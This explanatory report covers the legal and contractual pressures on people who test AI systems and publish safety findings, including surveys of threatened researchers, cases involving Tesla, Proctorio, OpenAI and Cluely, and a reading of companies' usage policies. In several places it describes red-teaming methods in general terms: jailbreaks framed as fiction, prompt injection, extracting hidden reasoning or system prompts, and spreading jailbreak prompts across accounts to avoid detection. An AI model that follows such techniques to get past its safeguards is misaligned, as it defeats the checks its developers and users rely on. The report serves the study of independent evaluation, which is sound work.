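# Legal Threats Against Researchers Who Publish AI Evaluation and Safety Findings, and How to Disclose Findings Responsibly

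## Independent testing of AI systems and the ways a company can object

Independent evaluation of an AI system is testing by people who neither work for the company that built it nor answer to that company for their results. These testers include academics, nonprofit staff, journalists, artists and hobbyists. They usually begin after the system is released, and they look for behavior that could hurt someone, such as giving instructions for making a weapon, reciting a private address from the training data, or stating the wrong dose of a medicine. Many then publish what they find. Some companies pay outsiders for reports of security flaws, but companies have also closed testers' accounts, and their contracts often leave open the possibility of legal action.

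One argument for outside testing is that companies have a conflict of interest when they evaluate their own systems. Rumman Chowdhury, who leads Humane Intelligence, objected at a workshop that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. Outsiders also find flaws that companies miss. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, March 2024) lists flaws that researchers found in models already on sale, including weak safeguards in languages with little training data and ways to remove a model's safety training through the company's own customization service. The same month, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbor, a company's promise not to sue or suspend researchers who follow stated rules.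 A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that none of the seven developers in the same team's review offered comprehensive protection.

### What testers do, and what counts as good faith

Much of this work is called red teaming, which means testing a system by acting as an adversary would, to find its flaws. The term comes from security, where a red team has the owner's authorization to attack. AI researchers use it more loosely, so someone who red-teams a public chatbot may not have anyone's permission. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its safeguards should prevent, such as a forbidden request presented as a scene in a novel. Testers can also find flaws without bypassing any safeguards, for example when a chatbot answers a plain question about a child's medicine with a dangerous dose.

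Good-faith research is testing done to find or fix flaws, in a way designed to avoid harm, with results used mainly for safety. The wording comes from a 2022 US Department of Justice policy on charging computer crimes, which covers only security flaws. Longpre and colleagues extended it to any unwanted behavior that a company's rules forbid users to elicit. Because the term describes a researcher's purpose and methods rather than whether they had permission, a researcher can act in good faith and still break a contract.

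Coordinated disclosure, often called responsible disclosure, is reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishing after an agreed delay, the embargo. It grew out of a dispute some thirty years ago. Some security researchers held that companies would not repair software until they were publicly embarrassed, while companies answered that publishing an unrepaired flaw helped attackers. Under the compromise, researchers would delay publication and companies would fix the flaw. In a talk that appears in Schneier on Security's *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure*, Kendra Albert argued that legal agreements around disclosure now silence researchers while letting companies leave flaws unfixed.

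### Testing from outside and testing by invitation

Companies also arrange outside tests themselves, and these have grown quickly. Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry body of the large developers, describes such assessments as a way to confirm a company's safety claims and add expertise. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Anthropic explained that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* said that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company.

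Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the conditions of one of these arrangements in unusual detail. The nonprofit's staff get six weeks on site, starting in early December 2026, with access to a handful of models, their raw reasoning text and some of OpenAI's unpublished alignment tests. Transluce takes no payment and keeps editorial control of its report. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides on any request for further access. It also receives the report before release and can request redactions of non-public information. Results about unreleased models stay out of the public version, but an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the full text. Transluce says it will report which requests OpenAI declined and whether redactions affected its conclusions.

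A university group that tests a company's chatbot as an ordinary paying customer can work without the company choosing its staff or reading its draft, but its limited access makes its tests less thorough. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access, in which the tester sends questions and sees only outputs, from white-box access, in which the tester can also inspect and retrain the model's internals, with grey-box access in between. According to the paper, a tester limited to the commercial product cannot reliably establish what the underlying model can do, because added filters can hide its abilities and query limits can leave too few answers for sound statistics. Such testing also comes too late to influence the decision to release the model.

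Those are serious obstacles for someone testing whether a model could help build a pathogen. They matter much less for testing what the product tells its customers, because the customers get the filters too.

Testing by invitation also has drawbacks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) relays an argument by Becerra Sandoval and Jing that the conditions of outside assessment can push assessors toward fast, quantitative tests and away from slower study of how people actually use a system. The remedies it lists include a legal right to publish critical findings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company they examine, which suggests that many experts in the field own such shares. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) attributes the advantage of third-party evaluation partly to evaluators' freedom from commercial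 and contractual ties to developers, and partly to the thousands of people willing to do the work. It adds that they need access to the models and the developers' permission.

### Why the company controls access

Longpre and colleagues point out that prominent chatbot models require an account and that the answers they give to other people are not visible. A researcher who wants to know what a chatbot tells users therefore has to become a user. By contrast, anyone can check a search engine's results without logging in or read a public post on social media.

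A researcher who opens an account to use a company's AI system accepts its terms of service, the contract that governs use of the system. The contract includes a usage policy, which lists permitted and forbidden uses of the model. Breaching the usage policy breaches the whole contract, so the company may close the account or sue. Many usage policies forbid the actions that make up a safety test. Stanford HAI noted in 2025 that companies did not allow researchers to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, even to assess threats to US national security.

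Buying access through a reseller does not avoid the problem and may add a second contract. OpenRouter resells access to many companies' models. Its *Red Teaming* page forbids red teaming without prior approval and lists platform-wide bans among the penalties.

The exception is a model with downloadable weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. A researcher can run a copy on a university computer, where the developer has no account to suspend. Longpre and colleagues gave this as a reason so much early red teaming concentrated on Meta's Llama 2. The download still comes with a license, and Llama 2's ended the user's rights if the user relied on the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation.

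### How a company can object

Companies have reasons besides embarrassment to object to published findings. Criminals can use a published jailbreak, and a finding can cost a company a lot of money. Techdirt reported that in June 2026 Anthropic shut off two newly released models after the US government placed export controls on them in response to a jailbreak that Amazon, an Anthropic investor, had brought to the government's attention. Companies also have trouble telling testers from attackers. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* notes that a system that monitors for repeated attempts to bypass safeguards could flag a researcher doing legitimate work.

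The usual responses run roughly from mild to severe as follows.

| Response | Who acts | Does it need a court? |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The AI company | No |
| Account suspension | The AI company or a reseller | No |
| Takedown notice | The company sends it; the website hosting the material removes it or refuses | No |
| Demand letter | The company's lawyer | No |
| Civil suit | The company, as plaintiff | Yes |
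| Complaint to police | The company complains; police and prosecutors decide what follows | Not for the complaint or a police visit; a conviction does, and a search of a home normally requires a judge's warrant |

A warning does the researcher no immediate harm, but it leaves a record, so a researcher who continues can no longer claim not to have known the rule. Companies don't have to give a warning, and Longpre and colleagues describe suspensions without warning or explanation.

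Suspending an account is the easiest response for a company, and it can do more damage than a lawyer's letter. It cuts off every project that depends on the account, including work unrelated to the disputed test. Opening a new account may not help. According to the same researchers, the image-generation company Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses. Yet a suspension is poor evidence that anyone at the company wanted to silence the researcher. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to company figures quoted by the campaign site No AI Lockout. Users filed 52,000 appeals and won about 1,700, or roughly 3 percent. The figures cover researchers and spammers alike, but no staff could have weighed that many cases individually with much care. Heavy use alone may set off a filter. In a forum post titled *Google AI Ultra Subscriber*, a developer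 reported losing access to Google's models in March 2026 after running automated test scripts that sent requests faster than usual, though the developer only inferred that the scripts caused the suspension.

A company can send a takedown notice to whoever hosts the paper, code or video instead of contacting the researcher. In the United States, these notices are usually based on copyright. A host that promptly removes material after a proper notice protects itself from liability for its users' infringement, so many hosts remove material before checking the claim. The researcher can send a counter-notice, and the host may then restore the material unless the complaining company sues. Hosts can also act under their own rules. In December 2025, Reddit banned a forum devoted to jailbreaking ChatGPT (PiunikaWeb, 2025). No evidence has shown that an AI company asked for the ban, though some users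 guessed that it was connected to Reddit's data deals with AI companies.

A demand letter alleges a legal wrong and tells the recipient to do or stop something, such as withdrawing a paper. It has no legal force of its own, and disagreeing with it is not an offense, but recipients take it seriously because it threatens a lawsuit. *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) found that threats disrupt researchers' work and cost them money even when the legal basis is doubtful and no suit follows. Its evidence comes from *Sticking their heads out above the parapets* (Park and Thomas, 2026), a study in which 36 computer science researchers described 130 projects and incidents over three decades. The sample can be used to describe such threats but not to measure how common they are.

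Those researchers named contract law most often as a legal risk, because ordinary research easily breaches terms of service. Two US statutes came next. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) punishes unauthorized access to computers and also allows private lawsuits. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which is separate from the act's takedown provisions, forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Researchers also mentioned fraud and defamation, which is a false statement that damages a reputation. Fraud is a risk because many studies use accounts with invented names or ages. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (Xiao and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem.

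Any company can file a civil suit on claims like these without a judge's approval, but it needs a judge's ruling to collect damages or block publication, unless the researcher settles. Settlements are common in civil litigation because defending even a weak case takes months and costs money.

Once a company complains to the police, prosecutors decide whether to bring charges, and the company cannot simply call them off. One participant in the study by Pisaniello and colleagues recalled that armed officers came after an attempt to warn people of a security incident; another reported spending many months in jail. Both accounts are anonymous and come from computer research in general, not from tests of chatbots, so they show how far such a dispute can go but not how likely that is for an AI researcher. The Justice Department's 2022 policy directs federal prosecutors not to bring charges over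 good-faith security research, but a later administration can withdraw it, and it does not cover every kind of AI testing.

### An invented case: three medical chatbots

The following case and its companies are invented. A university team wants to know whether medical chatbots give safe advice about doses. It writes 600 prompts and sends all of them to each of three chatbots. Most of the prompts are ordinary questions that a patient or parent might type, and the rest are jailbreaks. All three chatbots sometimes recommend a dose that could seriously injure someone.

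Testers need to send many prompts to detect rare failures reliably. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in every 100 replies, at random. A tester who sends 50 prompts has about a 60 percent chance of seeing no dangerous answers (0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times is about 0.61). With 600 prompts, that chance drops to about 0.2 percent. Testers therefore have a scientific reason to generate the volume of traffic that a company's monitoring is likely to notice.

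Company A sells access through an API, an interface that lets one program send prompts to another and collect the replies. A's customers pay for automated use, so 600 prompts in an afternoon may not look unusual, though the jailbreaks among them might. The company can cancel the team's access immediately.

Company B offers only a consumer app, and its terms forbid automated queries. The team can type 600 prompts by hand, which is slow, or use a script, which would clearly breach the contract and give B grounds to complain regardless of the results.

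Company C releases its model's weights for download. The team runs the model on the university's own machines, so C sees none of the prompts and has no account to close. C may learn of the test only when the team reports the flaw or publishes. It can still claim a breach of its license, ask the website hosting the team's data to take it down, or have a lawyer write to the university.

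## The record of legal threats and what they do to research

Most legal threats against researchers stay private, so nobody knows how common they are. A researcher who drops a project after a lawyer's letter rarely announces it, and a settlement may prohibit both sides from discussing the dispute. The evidence consists of interviews, small surveys and a public archive of known incidents. Nearly all of it comes from computer security rather than AI research.

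### What researchers report

The fullest account is Park and Thomas's interview study, published at USENIX Security 2026, a leading academic conference. Besides the 36 researchers, they interviewed eight people who support researchers in legal trouble, including lawyers. The interviews took 54 hours between November 2024 and January 2026, according to *Above the Parapets*, a summary by disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection of security research. The group has a stake in the study, which recommends its help to companies. All the researchers had some experience of legal risk in the United States or the United Kingdom, so the study leaves out researchers who never had any trouble.

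The study ranked legal risks by number of mentions, not lawsuits. Contract law ranked well ahead of the CFAA and the DMCA, which were followed by defamation, the UK's Computer Misuse Act and fraud, in that order. Gizmodo reported that in an earlier study by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, nearly half of the researchers called the DMCA a significant risk. The DMCA now has a temporary exemption for good-faith security research, though Pisaniello and colleagues found that it did not always reassure researchers. No comparable exemption covers contracts, and a company can write almost any restriction into its terms.

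Some participants abandoned projects or left a research area. One withdrew a conference talk, saying, "I just bowed and pulled the talk, simple as that." Another, threatened over work done in graduate school, could not eat and lost weight. More than one went to prison after a conviction that a court later overturned. Others carried on, and many described their work as a public service.

The most worrying effect in the study is stockpiling, where researchers find a security flaw and tell nobody, including the company, for fear of legal consequences. The flaw remains unfixed, so a criminal could find it independently, and the researcher's notes become worth stealing or buying. Three participants said that buyers, some of whom they could not identify, had offered them large sums for their stockpiles and their silence. One turned the money down but admitted considering it, because it was enough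 to move an entire family to a better neighborhood. The same could happen with a jailbreak that works on many models, although the study documents stockpiling only for security flaws.

Participants thought the danger was growing fastest in social computing, the study of how people behave on online platforms and how the platforms treat them. They linked the change to politics, and one described a university that closed whole research programs and laid off staff under political pressure. Testing whether a chatbot favors one political party is more like social computing research than like looking for software bugs, so AI evaluators may face the same hostility.

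### Two surveys

Surveys have so far given only rough estimates of how many researchers receive threats. The most recent is *Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026), published on DataBreaches.net, a news site about data leaks. Doe and Whittaker are journalists, and Doe writes under the pseudonym Dissent Doe. They advertised an online questionnaire on their own sites and social media from December 20, 2025 to January 18, 2026, and 90 security researchers and 22 journalists answered.

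Fifty-two percent of the researchers and 55 percent of the journalists had received a legal threat. Of those threatened, 73 percent consulted a lawyer and 63 percent neither retracted nor changed their work. Employers sometimes decided on a retraction to avoid a lawsuit. Other people gave in because they had no employer or lawyer to support them.

The report also puts the share with legal threats at 69 percent "overall", which fits its other numbers if the base is the 86 people who had received a threat of any kind, from companies or criminals, rather than the full sample. That gives about 59 people, or 53 percent of the full sample.

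Volunteers answered an advertisement about threats, so people who had been threatened were more likely to respond. The authors acknowledge this, and were surprised that almost a quarter of their respondents had never received any threat. The 53 percent figure is best read as showing that such threats are a familiar part of the job for many people, not as an estimate for the whole profession.

An older survey recruited people less selectively. For *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research*, Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues (2017) wrote to 1,369 people who had posted on mailing lists about security flaws. They described the survey as a study of the "challenges" researchers face, without mentioning the law, and mixed the question about legal worries with four about other obstacles, such as a lack of computing equipment. They received 110 usable answers.

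| | Gamero-Garrido and colleagues | Doe and Whittaker |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 110 vulnerability researchers | 90 security researchers, 22 journalists |
| Received a legal threat | 22% (about 24 people) | 53% (about 59 people) |
| Faced a lawsuit | 2 people | About 5 people |
| Changed work out of fear | 26% (about 29 people) | 44% (49 people) |

The rise from 22 to 53 percent may be due more to how respondents were recruited than to any change in companies' behavior. The figures in the last row also measure slightly different things, because the 2017 question was about fear of legal action and the later one was about fear of threats in general. Some respondents to the later question had received death threats from criminals.

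In both surveys, there was roughly one lawsuit for every twelve people threatened with legal action. The numbers are tiny, but they fit researchers' general impression that companies threaten far more often than they sue.

Some of the written answers from 2017 describe what Park and Thomas later called stockpiling. One respondent "sat on a vuln [vulnerability] for a decade". Another destroyed the notes and moved on, and a third passed the data anonymously to a journalist.

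### The disclose.io archive

Disclose.io also keeps *Research Threats*, a public list of legal threats against people who reported or published security flaws in good faith. In July 2026 it held 75 confirmed incidents going back to 2000. They involve voting machines, car keys, train software, transit cards, password managers and similar products, and none concerns an AI model or an evaluation of one. The newest incident is a May 2026 statement by Microsoft about a person who had published unpatched Windows flaws.

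Many entries in the archive record how the dispute ended. Often the company backed down once the threat became public. Carrier IQ, whose software logged activity on mobile phones, withdrew a demand letter to Trevor Eckhart in 2011 after bad publicity. Epic Games apologized in 2003 for what one of its executives called a moment of stupidity. Others delayed publication. In 2013 Volkswagen obtained a court injunction that stopped Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham from publishing flaws in the system that prevents thieves from starting luxury cars. The paper appeared two years later.

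Four computer science students in Malta emailed the company behind FreeHour, a student timetable app, about flaws they had found. They gave it 90 days to fix them and asked whether they might qualify for a reward. On legal advice, the company reported the email to the police as a possible threat. Officers arrested and strip-searched three of the students and searched their homes.

The list omits the cases involving Tesla, Proctorio and OpenAI described below, and its editors warn that they may leave out companies that use copyright notices broadly. Two of the 75 entries cover the same matter, the Missouri governor's threat to prosecute a newspaper reporter. The editors also side fairly openly with the researchers (they call staff at FreeHour "imbeciles"), so the entries are better as leads than as neutral accounts. The archive's contributors, who come from the security world, have recorded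 no AI cases, but some may have occurred.

### Cases involving AI products

#### Tesla and the Dawn Project

On August 9, 2022, the Dawn Project, a campaign group, released an advertisement about Tesla's driver-assistance software, then called Full Self-Driving Beta. The advertisement showed Tesla cars hitting child-sized mannequins on a test track. The group's founder, Dan O'Dowd, runs a company that supplies software to the car industry and had just run for the US Senate on the single issue of banning Tesla's system.

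Two days later, Tesla sent O'Dowd a demand letter alleging defamation and disparagement of its commercial interests (Tesla, 2022). It demanded that the group stop the advertisements, remove the videos and publish a retraction within 24 hours. It also asked who had paid for the tests and which regulators, if any, had endorsed the method, and told the group to preserve all related documents, a usual step before a lawsuit.

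Part of the letter was ordinary criticism of an experiment. Tesla cited a report by the car news site Electrek that the software was off during parts of the video. It also cited tests by an independent insurance institute in which two Tesla models avoided child dummies. If the software was off, the advertisement was false, and Tesla was entitled to object. According to Fortune (2022), the Dawn Project had already answered with a sworn statement that the software was on. O'Dowd refused to take the video down.

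Tesla is not known to have sued. The group bought Super Bowl advertisements in 2023 and 2024, according to Electrek (2024), which still considered the group's claims dubious. In February 2023 Tesla recalled the software after a US regulator found that it increased the risk of a crash, and O'Dowd declared partial victory (Hetzner, 2023). The recall concerned behavior such as running through intersections, so it did not settle whether the cars recognized children. O'Dowd was worth around a billion dollars, according to Electrek, and a doctoral student who received the same letter about the same video might well have taken it down at once.

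#### Proctorio, Ian Linkletter and Erik Johnson

Proctorio sells software that watches students through their webcams during exams taken at home and flags possible cheating. Ian Linkletter worked at the University of British Columbia, where some faculties used the software, and publicly criticized the company in 2020. According to the case summary in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Ian Linkletter v. Proctorio, Incorporated*, he then set up a test course to reach the company's instructional videos, which were unlisted on YouTube, so only people with the link could watch them. He posted links to seven of them on Twitter. When Proctorio disabled the links, he posted a screenshot showing that they no longer worked.

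Proctorio sued Linkletter in September 2020 for breach of confidence, copyright infringement and circumvention of a technical protection measure. It obtained a temporary injunction before he knew of the case. The order barred him from downloading or sharing material from the company's help pages.

Linkletter asked the court to dismiss the suit under a British Columbia law against SLAPPs (strategic lawsuits against public participation), which are brought mainly to silence criticism. In March 2022 the judge refused most of the request but narrowed the injunction. The Ubyssey's *Linkletter considering appeal after anti-SLAPP application against Proctorio lawsuit mostly refused* reported that the judge threw out part of the claim concerning the help site. The judge allowed the breach of confidence and copyright claims over the video links to proceed. An appeal failed in April 2023, and in January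 2024 the Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear the case.

The two sides settled in late 2025. The terms are confidential, but both said no money changed hands, according to *Former UBC employee and exam monitoring software company settle lawsuit* (Friesen, 2025). Linkletter said he felt he had won his life back. Reaching a settlement had taken five years, and the courts had never decided whether he did anything wrong.

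Linkletter shared the company's videos but had not tested its software. Erik Johnson, a college student in the United States, came closer to an evaluation. He read the code files that Proctorio saved on his computer when he installed it, and concluded that the software did not work as the company claimed and that it raised privacy and fairness concerns. In 2020 he published his findings on Twitter with links to excerpts of the code. Proctorio used copyright takedown notices to have some of the posts removed. In April 2021 Johnson sued the company, arguing that quoting code to criticize it was lawful. Lawyers at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, drafted the complaint (EFF, 2021). That case also ended in a settlement, in 2022.

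#### OpenAI's warnings about o1

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI showed users only a summary of the reasoning and gave several grounds for hiding the full text, including its competitive advantage. Some users tried to get the model to reveal the full text anyway. OpenAI sent them emails telling them to "halt this activity" and follow the terms of use and usage policies, and warning that they could lose access to the model after further violations.

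The filter seems to have been crude. PC Gamer reported that one user blamed the phrase "reasoning trace". It also reported that Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, received a warning inside the chat after telling the model not to mention its reasoning trace. Marco Figueroa of Mozilla got an email after a series of jailbreaks. "OpenAI, we are researching for good!" he protested in a post quoted by 80 Level.

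OpenAI based its warnings on the contract, and press reports do not describe closed accounts or lawsuits. The wording of users' prompts triggered the warnings, so OpenAI was not singling out people who had published findings. The effect on a study could still be severe, because a researcher who wants to know whether a model's stated reasons match its actual reasoning has to ask about the reasoning. Transluce's staff can now read raw reasoning text, but only at OpenAI's invitation.

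#### Takedown notices over prompts and code

In 2025 a security researcher said that Cluely had used a copyright notice to remove a post containing its system prompt, the hidden instructions a company gives a model before the user's first message. Reading a system prompt can reveal what the company told the model to conceal or promote. Cluely sells an assistant that reads the user's screen and listens in on calls to supply answers in real time, and advertises it as a way to "cheat" on everything, according to Fortune. The takedown claim rests on the researcher's word, so it is weaker evidence than the court records in the Proctorio cases.

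A much larger wave of notices came in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. The company sent more than 8,000 takedown requests in one day, according to Small (2026), in *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked Its Own Claude Code*. They targeted direct copies of the code, as *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* explains, and a version rewritten in another programming language appeared overnight. Anthropic was using copyright for its intended purpose, to protect a commercial product from copying, and was not objecting to a safety finding. But a researcher who posts long excerpts of such code to support a criticism can look much like someone distributing copies, particularly to a company sending thousands of notices.

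The details of other cases are less clear. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) reports that AI developers have targeted researchers over their work and told some of them to redact parts of it. Midjourney has also banned accounts used for research.

Neither the disclose.io archive nor the cases above include a lawsuit against an academic over a published evaluation of a language model. The closest is Proctorio's suit against Linkletter, a university employee who shared videos about exam software.

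### Pressure on policy critics

Companies also use legal tools against organizations that criticize them but don't test their models. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits as part of its defense against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who was trying to block the company's conversion into a more conventional business. A subpoena is a formal demand for documents or testimony, and in US litigation a party's lawyers can usually issue one without asking a judge first.

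One recipient was Encode, a small group that had campaigned for California's AI safety law, SB 53. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said publicly in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had served him at home with a subpoena for his private communications about the bill. He accused OpenAI of using the Musk case to intimidate critics. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that had published criticism of OpenAI's restructuring, also received a subpoena.

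Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that Encode had entered the dispute by filing a brief that supported part of Musk's case. He said that several groups had begun opposing the restructuring at about the same time, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding them and whether Musk was involved. Encode denied any involvement by Musk. OpenAI's explanation is a plausible reason to ask about funding and contacts with Musk, but a poor reason to ask about a state safety bill, which had little to do with whether OpenAI could restructure.

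None of this was a response to a model evaluation, and counting it as one would overstate the legal risk to evaluators. The two kinds of pressure can still overlap, since the same small nonprofit may test models and lobby for regulation. X Corp.'s suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had published research on hate speech on the platform, shows how a company can sue a critic over its research methods.

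### Whether few lawsuits means little risk

This record could be read as evidence that researchers worry too much. Roughly one threat in twelve led to a lawsuit in the surveys, most people who were threatened stood by their work, and no academic appears in these records as a defendant over a language-model evaluation. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues noted in 2017 that opponents of legal reform made a similar argument, dismissing the chilling effect (the loss of useful work to fear) as anecdotal.

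Lawsuit counts understate the effect of legal threats, because a demand letter that makes a researcher withdraw a paper does not lead to a lawsuit. The better measure is how many researchers drop or alter projects out of fear of legal action. In the 2017 survey, about 29 respondents had done so, while two had been defendants. Even the larger number may miss some of the effect, because a quarter of the respondents who said they had never feared legal action also agreed that legal concerns had put them off studying a product.

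Even a small chance of a suit can be a sensible reason to stop. Suppose a researcher faces a one-in-twelve chance of a suit that would cost $200,000 to defend. The average cost of ignoring the threat is nearly $17,000. A large university could absorb that and might well fight on principle. A graduate student who was sued could not pay the $200,000, however unlikely the suit had been. Linkletter spent five years as a defendant, though he never had to pay Proctorio damages.

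The objection is weakest for AI services. A security researcher who buys a router can keep testing it after the manufacturer complains, but an AI company can end a study by closing the researcher's account, and statistics on lawsuits will not include such cases.

Researchers' fear of legal action can exceed the danger, though, and Doe and Whittaker suspected that some of their respondents could not judge their own legal position. Companies also vary in how they treat researchers. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues had four established researchers ask 75 technology companies for permission to test their products. Of the 53 companies left after the team excluded unconfirmed and broken-off contacts, 15 agreed, often with conditions, and only five refused outright. The rest mostly did not reply or let the conversation lapse. Academics got permission in 13 of 33 cases and independent researchers in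 2 of 20. But the team struggled to recruit people to send the requests, and two candidates pulled out because they feared retribution from the companies.

Another weakness is that nearly all these numbers describe people who look for security flaws. No similar survey has asked AI evaluators how many projects they dropped or what they might have found. The 350 signatures on the 2024 open letter show that concern is widespread, but not how much research it has prevented. An evaluator of language models seems unlikely to end up in court and much more likely to lose an account or receive a warning. For the invented team testing medical chatbots, the practical worry is therefore that Company A will close the team's account after the first 200 prompts.

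## Reading the terms of service before testing

An AI company can close a tester's account without going to court if the tester breaks its terms, so a research team should read those terms before sending a prompt. They are usually spread over several documents. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) govern the ChatGPT accounts that individuals open, while a separate services agreement covers the API. OpenAI's usage policies apply to both. Its *Service terms* (2026) add rules for particular products and override the main agreement where they conflict. Anthropic also has one contract for its consumer apps and another for its API. Its *Usage Policy* applies to users of either, and to people who access Claude through a cloud provider or an authorized reseller.

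Anyone who accepts OpenAI's API agreement for an organization promises that they have the authority to bind it. A graduate student who clicks "I agree" on behalf of a university probably doesn't have that authority.

The terms can also change during a study. OpenAI's current usage policies took effect on November 20, 2026, and Anthropic's on November 12, according to ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms. Software writes the site's summaries and nobody checks them, so they are useful for noticing a change but not for interpreting it. If a team had tested both companies' models from October to December, both sets of rules would have changed during its study. Researchers should keep a dated copy of each version.

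### Jailbreaks and forbidden content

OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid jailbreaks. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) ban "circumventing our safeguards", and Anthropic bans intentionally bypassing its guardrails "without prior authorization". Anthropic's examples are jailbreaking and prompt injection (planting instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page). A researcher who asks about a child's medicine and happens to get a dangerous answer has not intentionally bypassed a guardrail.

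Other companies have similar rules, some with exceptions. Google's December 2024 prohibited-use policy for generative AI forbade getting around safety filters but allowed for exceptions on scientific or educational grounds. xAI's January 2025 policy exempted official red teams and people with the company's permission. Meta's use policy for Llama 3.2, a model with downloadable weights, forbade intentionally circumventing safety measures, so a tester who downloads a model may still be subject to a ban on jailbreaking.

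OpenAI also bans "unsolicited safety testing" without defining it. Read literally, the phrase covers a team that sends only ordinary medical questions, since OpenAI didn't ask for the test. The same document permits "model evaluation and benchmarking", but this permission appears in a section on training other models and applies "within these boundaries", so OpenAI could argue that the ban on safety testing still applies. The ban could instead refer to using ChatGPT to probe other people's systems uninvited, since it comes shortly after a rule against breaking into them.

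A researcher therefore has a reasonable argument that harmless benchmarking is allowed. When the wording of a standard contract is unclear, courts often favor the party that did not write it. This rule is in the civil code of California, whose law governs OpenAI's consumer terms. But it helps only if a dispute reaches a judge or arbitrator, and OpenAI can apply its own reading when it decides whether to close an account.

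The lists of forbidden subjects need the same close reading, because some bans concern a purpose and others concern the content itself. OpenAI's ban on "weapons development" concerns a purpose, and someone checking whether ChatGPT refuses to explain how to make a bomb is not developing one. Anthropic's policy bans requests for sex acts, so someone testing whether Claude writes pornography breaks it by asking. The policy also bans creating "false or misleading information related to medical, health, or science issues". That ban appears under a heading about disinformation, but its literal wording also covers a test designed to produce wrong drug doses.

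Anthropic forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models", which could surprise researchers who study how models behave under pressure. An experiment that repeatedly threatens Claude with deletion might look like a violation in the logs, though the word "needless" leaves room for a study with a good reason.

Other clauses pose less risk to the medical team than they seem to. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review medical advice before it reaches someone who might rely on it, but no patient sees the team's test results. The company's policy also permits security research if the system's owner authorizes it or if it is part of a bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws within a stated scope. That passage covers using Claude to test computer systems and does not permit users to attack Claude itself.

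### Automated queries

A script that is normal use under an API contract can breach a consumer one. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users not to "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output". Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) forbid access "through automated or non-human means" unless the user has an API key or explicit permission. These clauses cover a program that opens the chatbot's website, types 600 questions and saves the answers, even if every question is harmless.

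Switching to the API solves the contract problem but changes what the team is testing. A consumer app may add hidden instructions and filters, so the API's answers may not match those a worried parent would get from the app. To test the app itself, the team can type the questions by hand, which would take ten hours for 600 questions at one minute each.

Dividing the work among colleagues can also break the terms. OpenAI forbids getting around rate limits, which cap how much a user can send in a given time. Anthropic forbids using multiple accounts to avoid detection or to send similar prompts that break its policy. Anthropic's rule appears to cover colleagues who split a list of jailbreaks among their accounts, but not those who openly type ordinary questions into their own accounts.

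Anthropic's consumer terms also limit "evaluation purposes" to personal, non-commercial use. This limit appears in a passage about trial access, so it concerns customers deciding whether to buy and has little to do with safety evaluation.

### Reverse engineering and training on outputs

Reverse engineering means working out how a product is built by examining it. OpenAI's consumer terms forbid attempts to discover the "underlying components" of its services, including its models, except where the law protects such attempts. Anthropic's commercial terms, as excerpted on ConductAtlas, forbid customers to "reverse engineer or duplicate the Services". Asking a chatbot questions and counting the bad answers is not reverse engineering in any ordinary sense, but trying to extract its system prompt or reconstruct part of the model from its replies comes much closer. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, which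 the company has since replaced, named "model extraction or stealing attacks".

OpenAI warned users who tried to see o1's hidden reasoning, and its usage policies now also forbid attempts to extract "protected reasoning" by unauthorized access, reverse engineering or circumvention of safeguards. This is narrower than a ban on mentioning the subject, so a researcher who simply asks a model to explain its answer seems to stay within the rule, while one who uses a jailbreak to get the full reasoning does not.

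Clauses against building competing models can affect how a safety team grades its results. Suppose the medical team collects thousands of answers and trains a small model to sort them into safe and dangerous. OpenAI restricts training models that compete with its own or serve as substitutes for them, and a dose checker probably does neither. Anthropic's policy forbids using outputs "to train an AI model" without authorization, whether or not the model competes with Claude. Under that wording, the team needs permission to train its grading model.

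OpenAI's rule also covers scores, rankings and corrections used to train a rival, as well as outputs from an "evaluation" later supplied for that purpose. A team that sends its graded answers to another AI company for training would clearly be at risk. If the team posts the data for other scientists and a company trains on it without asking, the team has a good argument that it did not supply the data for training. A notice on the download page forbidding such use would strengthen that argument.

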